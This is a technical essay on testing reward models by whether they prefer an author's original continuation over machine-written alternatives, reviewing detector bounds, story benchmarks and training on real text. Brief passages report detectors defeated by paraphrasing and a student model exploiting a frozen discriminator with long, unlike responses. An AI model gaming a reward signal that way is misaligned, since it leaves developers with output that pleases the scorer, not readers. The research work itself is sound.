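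Sadasivan and colleagues found that paraphrasing can defeat detectors with little loss of quality. They had a language model reword machine-written news passages, in some cases several times, and then ran the detectors again. For detectors that need no special training, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) fell from 96.5% to 25.2%. AUROC is the chance that a detector correctly orders a random machine text and a random human text. People gave 89% of the paraphrases one of the top two grades out of five for grammar or text quality, and the paper describes the loss of quality as slight. If the paraphrases were slightly worse, a judge of quality should have found the human texts easier to pick out after paraphrasing, but the detectors fell well below chance.

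### The ceiling set by the generator

How high a reward model can score depends on how different the generator's writing is from the author's. The usual measure is the total variation distance, or TV, which is half the sum of |p(y | x) − q(y | x)| over all possible continuations. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no continuation in common. Sadasivan and colleagues prove that every detector satisfies

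AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When one original and one alternative are drawn independently after the same prefix, AUROC equals pairwise accuracy, so the limit also applies to a recovery test.

To prove the bound, take any threshold score and let F be the share of alternatives above it. The share of originals above it is at most F + TV, and can't exceed 1. Pairwise accuracy is the average of the originals' share as the threshold falls and F rises from 0 to 1. It is therefore at most the integral of min(F + TV, 1) over that range, which equals 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

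The best detector cannot always reach this limit, but its pairwise accuracy is at least (1 + TV)/2, counting ties as half. A detector achieves that accuracy if it gives one point to any text more probable under p than under q, and zero to everything else.

| TV | Best scorer reaches at least | No scorer can exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 59.5% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 75.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87.5% |
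| 0.9 | 95% | 99.5% |

If the generator imitates the author perfectly, every reward model scores 50% on average, including one that judges quality flawlessly. A low score can therefore mean that the reward model is poor or that the generator is good. If the total variation distance between the generator and the author is 0.1, a score of 59% would be close to the maximum.

The limit also depends on chunk length. Suppose an author starts 40% of sentences with a pronoun, a generator starts 60% that way, and their writing is otherwise identical. For a single sentence, TV is 0.2 and no scorer can exceed 68%. For ten independent sentences, TV is about 0.47 and the limit is 86%. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in one document are often correlated, which makes this growth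 less certain for ordinary prose. Even with correlated sentences, though, TV for a longer chunk is never lower than TV for its opening. As the previous section explained, longer chunks give a reward model more evidence of quality, but they also give it more evidence of authorship.

An experimenter can't calculate TV because there are far too many possible continuations. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated it roughly by sorting all tokens into five groups and comparing sequences of groups in GPT-2's output and in human web text. The estimated distance fell as the GPT-2 models got larger. Those models are now old, and the comparison discards nearly everything a reader would notice, so the estimate doesn't give a usable limit for a test today. A detector can provide a lower bound instead. If a detector reaches 95% pairwise accuracy on the test's own candidates, the formula implies a TV of at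 least 0.68.

### The ceiling set by quality

A reward model that judges only quality faces a different limit. Let g be the share of pairs in which the original really is better, and let a be the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the better text. If its errors are equally likely whether the original or the alternative is better, then

pairwise accuracy = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − a)

The first term covers pairs in which the reward model correctly prefers the original, and the second covers pairs in which it does so by mistake.

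Suppose the original is better in 75% of pairs. A perfect judge of quality then has a pairwise accuracy of 75%, because it chooses the alternative in the 25% of pairs where the alternative is better. A judge that picks the better text 80% of the time gets 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65%. The table compares these judges with two authorship detectors whose choices are unrelated to quality.

| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Prefers the better text |
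|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge of quality | 75% | 100% |
| Judge that is right 80% of the time | 65% | 80% |
| Strong authorship detector | 95% | 72.5% |
| Weak authorship detector | 65% | 57.5% |

The strong detector has the highest pairwise accuracy, but it would be a worse guide to quality than the judge that gets 65%. In every 100 pairs, it chooses the original 95 times, although the original is better in only 75. It must therefore choose the original in at least 20 of the 25 pairs where the alternative is better. A result clearly above g is a warning that the reward model is responding to something other than quality.

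A result below g is ambiguous. The 80% judge and the weak detector both score 65%, and without assumptions about the pattern of errors, a model with that score could prefer the better text anywhere from 40% to 90% of the time. With g at 75%, the 74% pairwise accuracy in the previous section's worked example could come from a judge of quality that is right 98% of the time or from a mediocre authorship detector.

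The corresponding limit on the recovery rate depends on how the original's wins are distributed across branch points. If the original has the same 75% chance against every alternative at every branch point, it beats all three alternatives 0.75³, or 42%, of the time. If it beats every alternative at three-quarters of the branch points and none at the rest, it beats all three 75% of the time. A perfect judge's recovery rate could be anywhere between 42% and 75%, so we can't call the worked example's 55% too high without knowing more about the texts.

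To use either limit, an experimenter has to estimate g by having people compare originals with alternatives without knowing which is which. An estimate from 200 independent pairs has a 95% interval of about six points each way, so a reward model that scores two points above the estimate gives little cause for concern. g also depends on the generator. Choosing the better text is one way of choosing the original, so g can't exceed the generator's limit, and it falls towards 50% as the generator approaches perfect imitation.

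### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behavior, instead of finding behavior that maximizes a given reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assume that the behavior is optimal and begin by describing every reward function that would make it so. There are usually many, including a reward of zero for every action, which fits any demonstration because it makes all behavior equally good. One way to narrow the choice is to prefer rewards under which even a single departure from the demonstrated behavior greatly reduces the total reward.

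A recovery test checks whether a given reward model fits the author's choices. A model that scores every text zero doesn't pass, because it produces only ties, and it scores no better than chance when credit for ties is split. But many other reward models can fit the same choices. Some differences between them are harmless, such as doubling every score, which leaves best-of-N unchanged. More serious differences appear on texts outside the test, such as those a language model starts to write once it trains on the scores.

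Chi and colleagues saw this happen with a discriminator. They trained it for two epochs (passes through the data) to tell a frozen student's responses from the teacher's, then used it as a fixed reward model. After about 300 training steps, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that were very unlike the teacher's. The discriminator had learned to separate the teacher's writing from the student's earlier writing, which presumably contained few such responses. When the discriminator kept learning alongside the student, training remained stable for thousands of steps. Even then, a discriminator can fall behind. In one run of this method, Ma and colleagues found that the discriminator averaged 89% accuracy on the student's latest responses but fell below 50% six times, with a low of 41%.

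*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presents a discriminator that separates the reward from the learner's own probabilities. It has the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

where π is the learner's probability of an action and f serves as the reward. The discriminator's log odds are f − log π. At its best, these equal the log ratio of the expert's probability to the learner's, which leaves f = log p. For a recovery test, this would remove the generator from the score, but what remains is the probability that the author would write the passage. "He went to bed" may be much more probable than any one memorable sentence, so it would score higher. Treating log p as quality requires another assumption, that authors write better continuations more often and in the right proportions.

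Assuming that the author behaved optimally also doesn't guarantee that the original passage is the better one. In reinforcement learning, an optimal action maximizes total reward over time, so it can earn very little immediately. Similarly, a detail like the keeper's pencil may matter only chapters later, so the best choice for the book can produce the worse passage.

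## Do existing reward models prefer human originals to machine text?

The published experiments closest to a recovery test compare complete human texts or paragraphs with machine versions of the same material. In most of them, general-purpose scorers chose the machine version more often than they would by chance. The main exception is a widely used reward model that nearly always chose the human version of short passages by famous authors.

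### Whole stories

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces StoryRMB, the benchmark closest in format to a recovery test. Each of its 1,133 instances has a short premise and four complete stories based on it. The reward model scores all four and is correct if the story labeled best gets the highest score, so chance is 25%, as in a recovery test with one original and three alternatives.

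In 624 of the instances, language models wrote all four stories. Four other language models scored them, and the researchers measured the agreement between the resulting rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. In the 230 instances where the average tau was below 0.6, human annotators ranked the stories. In the other 394, annotators checked the ranking based on the four scoring models' average scores, and kept it if they couldn't decide.

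The remaining 509 instances are more like a recovery test. Each has three machine stories and one human story from WritingPrompts, a collection of stories that Reddit users wrote in response to prompts. Xia and colleagues assumed that the human story was the best of the four and asked annotators only to verify this. According to *StoryAlign*, they began with 600 such instances and dropped 91 that annotators marked "unsure". That leaves 509, so the annotators never rejected the human story. This is surprising when Reddit stories are compared with stories by models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it suggests that the check was lenient. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people who rated human and machine stories without knowing their source found them largely indistinguishable in quality. The only significant differences, in authenticity and elaboration,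 favored the machine stories.

The table shows how existing models did on all 1,133 instances.

| Scorer | Type | Correct (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Language-model judge | 66.3% |
| Grok 3 | Language-model judge | 62.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language-model judge | 56.8% |
| ArmoRM 8B | Reward model | 49.7% |
| Skywork-Reward 27B | Reward model | 32.7% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | Reward model | 31.0% |
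| InternLM2-Reward 20B | Reward model | 21.3% |
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | Reward model | 18.7% |
| QRM 8B | Reward model | 14.9% |

The standard error of a chance result is about 1.3 points here, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the three lowest scores. The three judges beat every existing reward model, but they may have had an advantage on the machine-only instances, where other language models had supplied many of the labels. (A reward model that Xia and colleagues trained specifically for stories got 75.0%.)

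Xia and colleagues report that existing models did significantly worse on the instances with a human story, and conclude that these models tend to favor machine-written stories. Their bar chart of the comparison has no printed values, but the overall results limit what those values could be. GPT-4o was right about 751 times. Even if it got all 624 machine-only instances right, it must have chosen the human story in about 127 of the other 509, or 25%. That is the chance rate, so GPT-4o can't have been noticeably below chance. Skywork-Reward 8B was right about 351 times, so it was below chance on the human stories if it got more than 36% of the machine-only instances right.

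A method can therefore do worse on human stories without preferring machine stories. *StoryAlign* gives exact figures for one further method, in which a language model grades each story. This method chose the labeled story in 94% of machine-only instances and 54% of those with a human story. If it was choosing among four stories, as in the main experiment, 54% is more than twice the 25% expected by chance.

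StoryRMB's candidate stories average about 3,000 words and share only a premise, so they can differ in plot, setting and characters. In a recovery test, the candidates all continue the same long prefix, which has already fixed most of these.

### Reward models as detectors

Researchers looking for ways to detect machine text had already noticed that reward models gave it high scores. *ReMoDetect* (Lee, Tack and Shin, 2024) used a small public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, without further training, to separate human texts from machine ones, treating a high score as a sign of machine authorship. On stories by people and by GPT-4, the AUROC was 92.8%, so the human stories outscored the machine ones in only about 7% of comparisons.

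The effect was smaller when averaged over stories, news articles and biomedical answers. Human texts scored higher in 21% of comparisons with GPT-4, 19% with Llama 3 70B and 36% with Gemini Pro. The gap was narrower for biomedical answers, where experts had written the human texts, than for stories and essays. Three larger reward models also tended to score machine stories above human ones.

In the examples Lee and colleagues print, the human and machine texts begin with the same words, so the experiment resembles a recovery test with one branch point near the start of each text and one alternative continuation. But AUROC compares every human text with every machine text, including those on other subjects, whereas a recovery test compares only continuations of the same prefix.

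Lee and colleagues then trained the reward model to score machine text even higher, and its average AUROC for detecting GPT-4 text rose from 79.0% to 97.9%. The 97.9% comes from a purpose-built detector, so it is a poor guide to how an ordinary reward model would behave.

### Why training on preferences could cause this

*ReMoDetect* argues that machine text scores higher than human text because developers train chat models to produce text with high estimated preference. Lee and colleagues compare this to a Go program that trains to win and surpasses human experts.

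We can make the argument exact with the training objective of Ziegler and colleagues, which rewards high scores and penalizes drift from the starting model ρ. The model π that maximizes this objective is

π(y | x) = ρ(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β [log π(y | x) − log ρ(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

If the starting model writes exactly like human authors, the previous section's formula for the best scorer becomes log ρ − log π. The reward is −β times this quantity, plus a constant for each prefix, so it ranks continuations of the same prefix in the reverse order. Under this assumption, a reward model gets the lowest possible pairwise accuracy against a generator fully optimized for its scores, regardless of which texts are better.

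Suppose the author of the lighthouse story and the starting model both describe the keeper's actions 80% of the time and his feelings 20% of the time. The reward model scores feelings one point higher, and β is 0.5. After training, the generator describes feelings 65% of the time. The original then scores higher than an alternative in 7% of pairs, lower in 52%, and the same in 41%. With ties counted as half, pairwise accuracy is 28%.

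*Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* (2026) uses this relationship to detect machine text. It computes a reward score from an open chat-tuned model and its base model, and treats a high score as evidence that a language model wrote the text.

The derivation applies to the reward model used to train the generator, but OpenAssistant's reward model was not used to train GPT-4. The explanation covers Lee and colleagues' results only if reward models from different developers reward similar features. This is plausible, since many learn from comparisons between chatbot answers.

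A result in *ReMoDetect* also complicates the explanation. The purpose-built detector identified text from a version of the open model OLMo trained on example answers but not on preferences, with an AUROC between 94% and 99%, depending on the type of text. Lee and colleagues suggest that the example answers already reflected human preferences. Alternatively, machine text may share a style for other reasons, and the detector may have learned to recognize it.

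### Passages by famous authors

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, tested scorers on shorter passages. They took 280 paragraphs from *New Yorker* stories by writers such as Alice Munro and Annie Ernaux and had a language model summarize the plot and features of each. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then each wrote a paragraph of similar length from the summary, in the style of the named author. This produced 560 pairs, called Synthetic Mirror, in which the author's paragraph is assumed to be better.

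A second set, Style Mimic, has 150 pairs in which both writers are human. For each pair, a student in a creative writing master's program imitated a paragraph by an award-winning author, working from a detailed description of its content. The author's version is again assumed to be better, and the table shows how often each scorer chose it.

| Scorer | Author vs. machine | Author vs. student |
|---|---|---|
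| Pangram, a detector of AI text | 100% | 47.3% |
| WQRM, a writing-quality reward model | 99.8% | 67.3% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | 90.3% | 34.0% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 47.3% |
| o1 | 25.8% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 47.7% |

Chance is 50% in both columns. Pangram identified every machine paragraph but was close to chance when both writers were human, which illustrates that a scorer can do well on the first task without judging quality.

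Chakrabarty and colleagues trained their own model, WQRM, on machine-written paragraphs and on versions of them edited by professional writers, so its training data included nothing that a person wrote from scratch. It still almost always scored the famous authors above the machines. Its 67.3% on Style Mimic shows that it had learned to do more than spot machine text, and a separate experiment supports this. The researchers generated 20 edits of each of 100 machine drafts and used WQRM to select the best. Nine professional writers then ranked that edit against a random edit and the first draft, with no human original for comparison. The selected edits had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for random edits and 2.26 for first drafts.

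The judges' results are harder to explain as a general inability to recognize good prose. OpenAI's o1 agreed with the benchmark 68.7% of the time when the author's paragraph was paired with a student's, but only 25.8% of the time when it was paired with a machine's. Something about the machine paragraphs outweighed whatever o1 had used to tell the human writers apart. One of the paper's examples suggests what this might be. Ernaux describes a dinner at a restaurant in Tours where she and her father felt looked down on. In the machine version, the narrator explains that this was the moment social class became visible. A language model chose the machine version and praised its emotional depth.

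Skywork-Reward has the opposite pattern. It scored the author's paragraph above the machine's in 90.3% of pairs, but above the student's imitation in only 34.0%. A preference for machine text can't explain the second result, because people wrote both paragraphs. The students may have written in a plainer or more explicit style that the reward model scores highly, although Chakrabarty and colleagues did not test this.

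### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Skywork-Reward 8B did very well on Synthetic Mirror but got only 31.0% on StoryRMB. The gap was wider for WQRM, which got 24.0% on StoryRMB, or about 272 correct answers. Even if all of those came from the 509 instances with a human story, WQRM would have chosen the human story in only 53% of them.

The benchmarks differ in several ways that could matter. Synthetic Mirror uses paragraphs of 200 to 400 words, similar in length to WQRM's training examples, while StoryRMB's stories are around ten times longer. Synthetic Mirror's human writers are much more accomplished than the typical Reddit contributor, and its machine text comes from older models. The language models behind the scorers may also have been trained on the *New Yorker* stories. Neither benchmark varies one of these factors while holding the rest constant, so we can't say which is responsible.

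Chunks of 250 tokens are closer in length to Synthetic Mirror's paragraphs, so a general reward model might succeed on chunks of well-known literary fiction. For ordinary stories, the StoryRMB results are probably a better guide to the quality of the originals, but not to the effect of length.

### Do scorers favor their own model's text?

*RewardBench 2* (2025) tested whether reward models favor text from the model they were built on, using 977 prompts and responses from eight models. Reward models ranked their own base model's responses slightly higher than other reward models did, and the difference was statistically significant. It is therefore sensible to use a generator with a different base from the reward model's. This would fix the problem if the reward model favored only its own base model's text.

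However, that wouldn't remove the broader preference for machine text. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that language-model judges preferred machine summaries to human ones, even when other, smaller models had written them. The preference was stronger when the two summaries shared less wording. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which examines results from an earlier study of this bias, reports no detectable extra preference among judges for their own model's text.

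Some of the shared preference may come from features of chatbot answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models chose structured responses, such as those with lists, 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. A recovery test on fiction would contain few lists and match the candidates' lengths, so these two biases should affect it less.

### What recovery rate should we expect?

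We can compare these results with a recovery test that has three alternatives if we assume that the scores of originals and alternatives follow normal distributions with the same spread. In *ReMoDetect*, human texts won 21% of comparisons against GPT-4, which corresponds to a recovery rate of about 5%, and 36% against Gemini Pro, which corresponds to about 14%. Skywork-Reward's pairwise accuracy of 90.3% on Synthetic Mirror corresponds to about 79%.

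For ordinary stories and a chat-tuned generator, a reasonable guess is that a general-purpose reward model will pick the original between 5% and 25% of the time, where chance is 25%. This range is uncertain because it is extrapolated from complete texts. The rate could be much higher for short passages by celebrated authors. It could also be much higher if the generator is a base model, which hasn't been trained to score well with a reward model.

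These estimates could also soon be out of date. The generators and judges named above were released in 2025 or earlier, and o3 chose the author on Synthetic Mirror more than twice as often as o1 did. But the problem still appears in more recent research. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, a language-model judge strongly favored the machine stories that human readers had found about as good as the human ones.

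### Is a result below chance a defect?

Random scores would produce a recovery rate near chance, so a rate well below chance means that the reward model consistently scores the alternatives higher because of some difference between them and the originals. Whether this is a defect depends on whose preferences the model should represent and what a developer uses it for.

Readers disagree about machine prose. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) found that expert judges preferred human writing to that of prompted language models in 82.7% of comparisons, while lay judges consistently preferred the machine writing. A reward model that accurately represents the lay judges would fail a recovery test on the same passages. It would be a poor choice for a literary magazine, even though it fits its training data.

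That defense fails if the intended readers don't share the preference. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, the judge gave every machine story a perfect score for originality, creativity and several other qualities. Its comparisons of the machine stories with the human ones also differed from those of human readers. A judge like this is useless for best-of-N selection on those qualities because all the drafts tie.

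Other scorers that prefer machine text can still choose well between drafts. The grading method in *StoryAlign* that got 54% with a human story present got 94% without one, although language models helped make the labels for the second figure. A reward model that added the same bonus to every machine-written passage would have a low recovery rate, but the bonus would cancel out when Weave compared several continuations from one generator, so it wouldn't affect the choice of branch.

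The bonus probably varies at least slightly between passages. If it is larger for passages with more of the typical machine style, best-of-N will select those passages more often, and reinforcement learning will train the generator to write more of them. For a developer who wants prose like the originals, that is a defect even if the reward model accurately reflects the preferences of the people who trained it.

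## Can a reward model be trained on the same signal?

Developers can also train on real continuations. The original becomes the preferred response and some other text becomes the rejected one, so nobody has to label the pair. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from 2024, applied this idea to language models by training a model to favor human-written responses over its own, then repeating the process with the new model's responses. Researchers have since trained reward models on real continuations too, and their results depended heavily on where the rejected text came from.

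### Rejecting real text from elsewhere

Fan and colleagues trained reward models on web pages about mathematics, without any generated text. Each training sequence consisted of a 512-token prefix and the 1,024 tokens that followed it. The reward model scored every pairing of a prefix and a continuation in a batch. For each prefix, the chosen response was its original continuation, and the rejected responses were the continuations of the other prefixes. A batch of 32 sequences therefore gave 32 × 31, or 992, comparisons.

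The training loss has two parts:

L = −avg log σ( r(xᵢ, yᵢ) − r(xᵢ, yⱼ) ) + λ [ avg r(xᵢ, yᵢ)² + avg r(xᵢ, yⱼ)² ]

Here yᵢ is the real continuation of prefix xᵢ, yⱼ is the continuation of a different prefix, and the averages cover the whole batch. The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The second part penalizes large scores, with λ = 0.01. Without this penalty, the model can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap on pairs it already ranks correctly, which makes it overconfident about noisy web data.

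Training used only 11 million tokens, or about 7,000 sequences. The table shows the gains on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of labeled preferences, for a reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B. Gains are in percentage points over the same model with an untrained scoring layer.

| Setting | Mathematics | Safety | Other | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main setting | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Batches of 8 instead of 32 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
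| Lower-quality web pages | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
| Cuts only at sentence boundaries | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |

Each figure is the highest the model reached during training, and different columns can come from different moments, which is how the overall gain in the last row can be smaller than the gain in every category. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because a developer without the benchmark wouldn't know when to stop training.

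Training improved the model, but from a low base. Five versions with untrained scoring layers averaged about 26%, and the trained model reached 36.2%. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model of the same size trained on curated preference pairs, scores 74.7%. Fan and colleagues' best model scored 57.0%, but they built it on an instruction-tuned 7B version of Qwen2.5, so some of its ability to judge responses may have come from that earlier tuning.

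Allowing cuts inside sentences helped a lot, and Fan and colleagues attribute this to the rejected text being harder to rule out. When they cut only at sentence boundaries, their procedure discarded many passages, and the sequences left in a batch tended to come from unrelated pages. A continuation about triangles is easy to reject after a prefix about probability. When they cut anywhere, many sequences in a batch were consecutive pieces of the same page, so the wrong continuations shared the prefix's topic and vocabulary. However, they did not vary the position of the cuts separately from the difficulty of the rejected text. Cuts inside sentences may also have helped because the right continuation has to complete a broken sentence, which provides a grammatical clue.

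This result is no reason to cut inside sentences in a recovery test, where the generator writes every alternative for the prefix in question.

### Fit is different from quality

The formula for the best scorer in a recovery test shows what this training rewards. That scorer computes log p(y | x) − log q(y | x), where p describes the author and q the source of the rejected text. Here, the rejected text comes from the same collection of documents, whatever the prefix. If we treat it as a random sample of continuations and ignore the penalty on large scores, q(y | x) becomes p(y), the overall probability of the continuation in the collection. The best score is then

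r(x, y) = log p(y | x) − log p(y) + c(x)

This measures how much more probable a continuation is after this prefix than after prefixes in general. If the sentence about the unmoving ship has a probability of one in a million after the lighthouse prefix and one in a trillion overall, its score, leaving out c(x), is log 1,000,000, or 13.8. A clumsier sentence about the same ship might be a hundred times less probable both after this prefix and overall, and it would get the same score. "He went to bed" could follow many stories, so it might be only ten times more probable here than overall. It would then score 2.3, even if it would end the scene well.

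The recovery test requires more than recognizing whether a continuation fits the prefix, because the alternatives fit it too. Given a prefix about the keeper, a generator will usually mention the keeper, the logbook or the weather. A reward model that has learned only to recognize fit could even prefer these alternatives to an original that introduces an unexpected character.

Existing reward models can already distinguish a text's real continuation from one that belongs to another passage. Fan and colleagues ran the 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 on a sample of their data and found that it scored the real continuations about 4 points higher on average than the mismatched ones. In a Bradley–Terry model, a 4-point lead corresponds to a 98% chance of being preferred. Many reward models do badly, however, when a capable language model wrote the rejected continuation.

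When both the preferred and rejected texts are real, the reward model can't succeed by detecting machine prose. But to teach the model something subtler than fit, a developer has to find rejected text that differs more subtly from the original. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) applies the method to images, training a model to score a picture's real caption above altered versions of it. The paper describes the choice of rejected examples as "the only place supervision enters". If the alterations change only colors, for example, the model gets no training signal about anything else.

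### Selecting and training with the scores

Fan and colleagues also tested their reward models with best-of-N selection, sampling up to 32 solutions to each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They compared the best accuracy at any N with the best accuracy from an untrained scoring layer. With the penalty on large scores, the gain was 5.4 points in the paper's table and 5.2 in its text. Without the penalty, it was 2.8.

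The larger difference appeared as N grew. With the penalty, accuracy rose and then leveled off, while without it, accuracy peaked at a small N and eventually fell below the accuracy of choosing at random. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model without the penalty occasionally gave a bad solution an extremely high score. One such error among 32 candidates is enough to determine the best-of-N choice. A recovery test with only three alternatives could easily miss this problem, since a rare error has few chances to appear at each branch point.

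They used reinforcement learning with the 7B reward model to train two Llama models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K and on MATH, which is harder.

| Source of the reward | MATH, 3B | GSM8K, 3B | MATH, 8B | GSM8K, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Untrained scoring layer | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
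| Reward model trained on web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

Training on web text accounts for only 2.1 of the 15.2 points that the reward model added to the smaller model's score on MATH. A scoring layer with random weights, attached to the same Qwen model, added 13.1. In the other three columns, the web text accounts for between 0.7 and 1.1 points. It is encouraging that the scores improved in all four columns, but the table gives one accuracy per configuration and no margin of error.

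The model trained on web text scored far below Skywork-Reward-V2 3B on RewardBench 2 but did slightly better as a reward on GSM8K. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), which trains models to score individual reasoning steps without labels, also concludes that accuracy is an incomplete guide to usefulness. The same is true of recovery rates, so a developer choosing between two reward models with similar rates should also compare the text each one selects.

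None of these experiments involved fiction or essays. Fan and colleagues say that their method could use any kind of web text, and that they chose mathematics because its benchmarks make the effects easier to measure. They leave other subjects and stronger optimization to future work.

Lower cost is one of their main motives, but machine-made labels are already cheap. They estimate that using GPT-4o to generate and judge the roughly 850,000 pairs in ten common preference datasets would cost about $5,700. For prose, a better reason to use real text may be to avoid copying the judge's preferences, including any preference for machine writing.

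### Rejecting machine text

Xia and colleagues first used the signal more directly to train StoryReward, the story-specific reward model from *StoryAlign*, with human-written stories as the chosen responses and machine-written ones as the rejected. Training converged quickly, but the model scored less than 30% on StoryRMB. They suggest that it had learned superficial differences in wording instead of quality.

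The score is lower than a good detector of human writing would get. A human story is the correct answer in about 45% of the benchmark's instances, so a model that always recognized the human story would have scored at least 45%. What the reward model learned from its training pairs didn't transfer well to the benchmark, possibly because the machine stories came from different generators and the best scorer depends on the generator.

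Xia and colleagues then built about 100,000 pairs in ways that made the two sides more alike.

| Method | Chosen text | Rejected text | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise back-generation | Human story with more readers | Human story with fewer readers | 6,000 |
| Rewriting | Human story | Machine rewrite with deliberate flaws | 30,000 |
| Guided continuation | Machine continuation based on the original | Machine continuation written without it | 10,000 |
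| Model comparison | Machine story from a larger model, or one that a judge preferred | Another machine story | About 54,000 |

Premise back-generation is a form of backtranslation. The researchers took two stories from the same genre or the same author's column on Douban, a Chinese website, and had GPT-4o write a premise that could have led to both. They labelled the story with more readers as the better one. Comparing two human-written stories removes the difference between human and machine prose, but popularity also depends on things like a story's title and when its author posted it.

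For the rewrites, a language model was instructed to damage a human story in a particular way, such as changing only the ending, giving a character different motives, breaking the link between cause and effect, or simplifying the language. In the lighthouse story, a rewrite could keep the eleven identical entries and the sharpened pencil but have the keeper record another day without ships. The two versions would share most of their words, so the reward model would have to attend to the ending. Xia and colleagues used 20 samples to check the assumption that the human version was better.

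Guided continuation is closest to the recovery test. Two language models continue the opening of a human story, but only one can see what the author wrote next. The researchers treat that model's continuation as the better one, an assumption they also checked on 20 pairs. For the lighthouse story, both continuations would be in machine prose, but one would include the unmoving ship. The comparison therefore concerns the author's decisions about events more than the author's style. But a reward model trained on such pairs gets no credit for recognizing a well-made sentence that the machine failed to preserve.

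Xia and colleagues measured how much each method contributed to their final reward model, which was built on Qwen3 8B. They replaced one method's pairs at a time with an equal number of pairs in which a larger model had written the chosen story and a smaller model had written the rejected one. Accuracy on StoryRMB fell from 75.0% to 73.9% without premise back-generation, 72.8% without guided continuation and 69.9% without rewriting. The first drop is small enough that it could be noise. Rewriting contributed the most, but it also supplied three times as many pairs as guided continuation and five times as many as premise back-generation.

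These pairs did not remove every shortcut. The stories that StoryReward selected had higher kurtosis in sentence length than the stories labeled best, meaning that they had more very short or very long sentences. This pattern is more typical of human writing, and the reward model may use it as a stand-in for quality.

A best-of-16 experiment gives better evidence that StoryReward learned something about quality. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, and human annotators ranked them. The Qwen version's pick ranked above that of each of five general reward models in 68% to 75% of cases, and below it in 14% to 26%. In the rest, both models picked the same story. Recognizing human authorship couldn't have helped, because the same model wrote all the candidates.

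### Predicting the next chapter

*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, by Alexander Gurung and Mirella Lapata, uses the real continuation to reward a plan, without any rejected text. A language model receives an outline of a book, a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It reasons about this material and writes a more detailed plan for the next chapter. A second, frozen copy of the model then measures how much the plan helps to predict the real chapter.

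The measurement uses perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens that actually occur. The improvement from a plan is

improvement = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without the plan)

The plan earns no reward if the improvement is below 0.05%, 0.5 if it is between 0.05% and 1%, 0.9 between 1% and 2%, and 1 from 2% upward. Because these percentages apply to every token, a 2% reduction in perplexity over a chapter of 2,500 tokens makes the author's exact text roughly 10²² times more probable. Before training, the 7B model's plans made the real chapters slightly harder to predict, with an average improvement of −0.06%. After training, the average improvement on the test books ranged from 0.6% for historical fiction to 1.7% for science fiction.

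Gurung and Lapata used 30 books published in 2024 or later, to reduce the chance that the model had seen them before. They trained and tested on different books, so the model couldn't do well just by learning the plot or style of a particular book. They had a model write chapters from the plans and paid people who work in creative writing to compare the results. Each comparison between two methods used 20 pairs of chapters, five from each of four test books, with one judgment per pair.

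Excluding ties, the annotators preferred chapters written from the trained plans over chapters written without a plan in 13 of 17 pairs. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable would occur about 2% of the time. They also preferred chapters from the trained plans over chapters from the untrained model's plans in 11 of 17 pairs, but a result at least that favorable would occur by chance about 17% of the time. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that trained planning helps, but only weak evidence that the training was responsible. Agreement between annotators on overall preference was also low, at 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

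The researchers checked their main assumption by comparing the improvement in perplexity with human judgments, and found a correlation of 0.33 across 60 pairs. The correlation is positive but weak, so a plan that makes the real chapter more predictable will often fail to produce the chapter that people prefer. The reward also favors plans that match the author's plot over plans for a different but equally good chapter.

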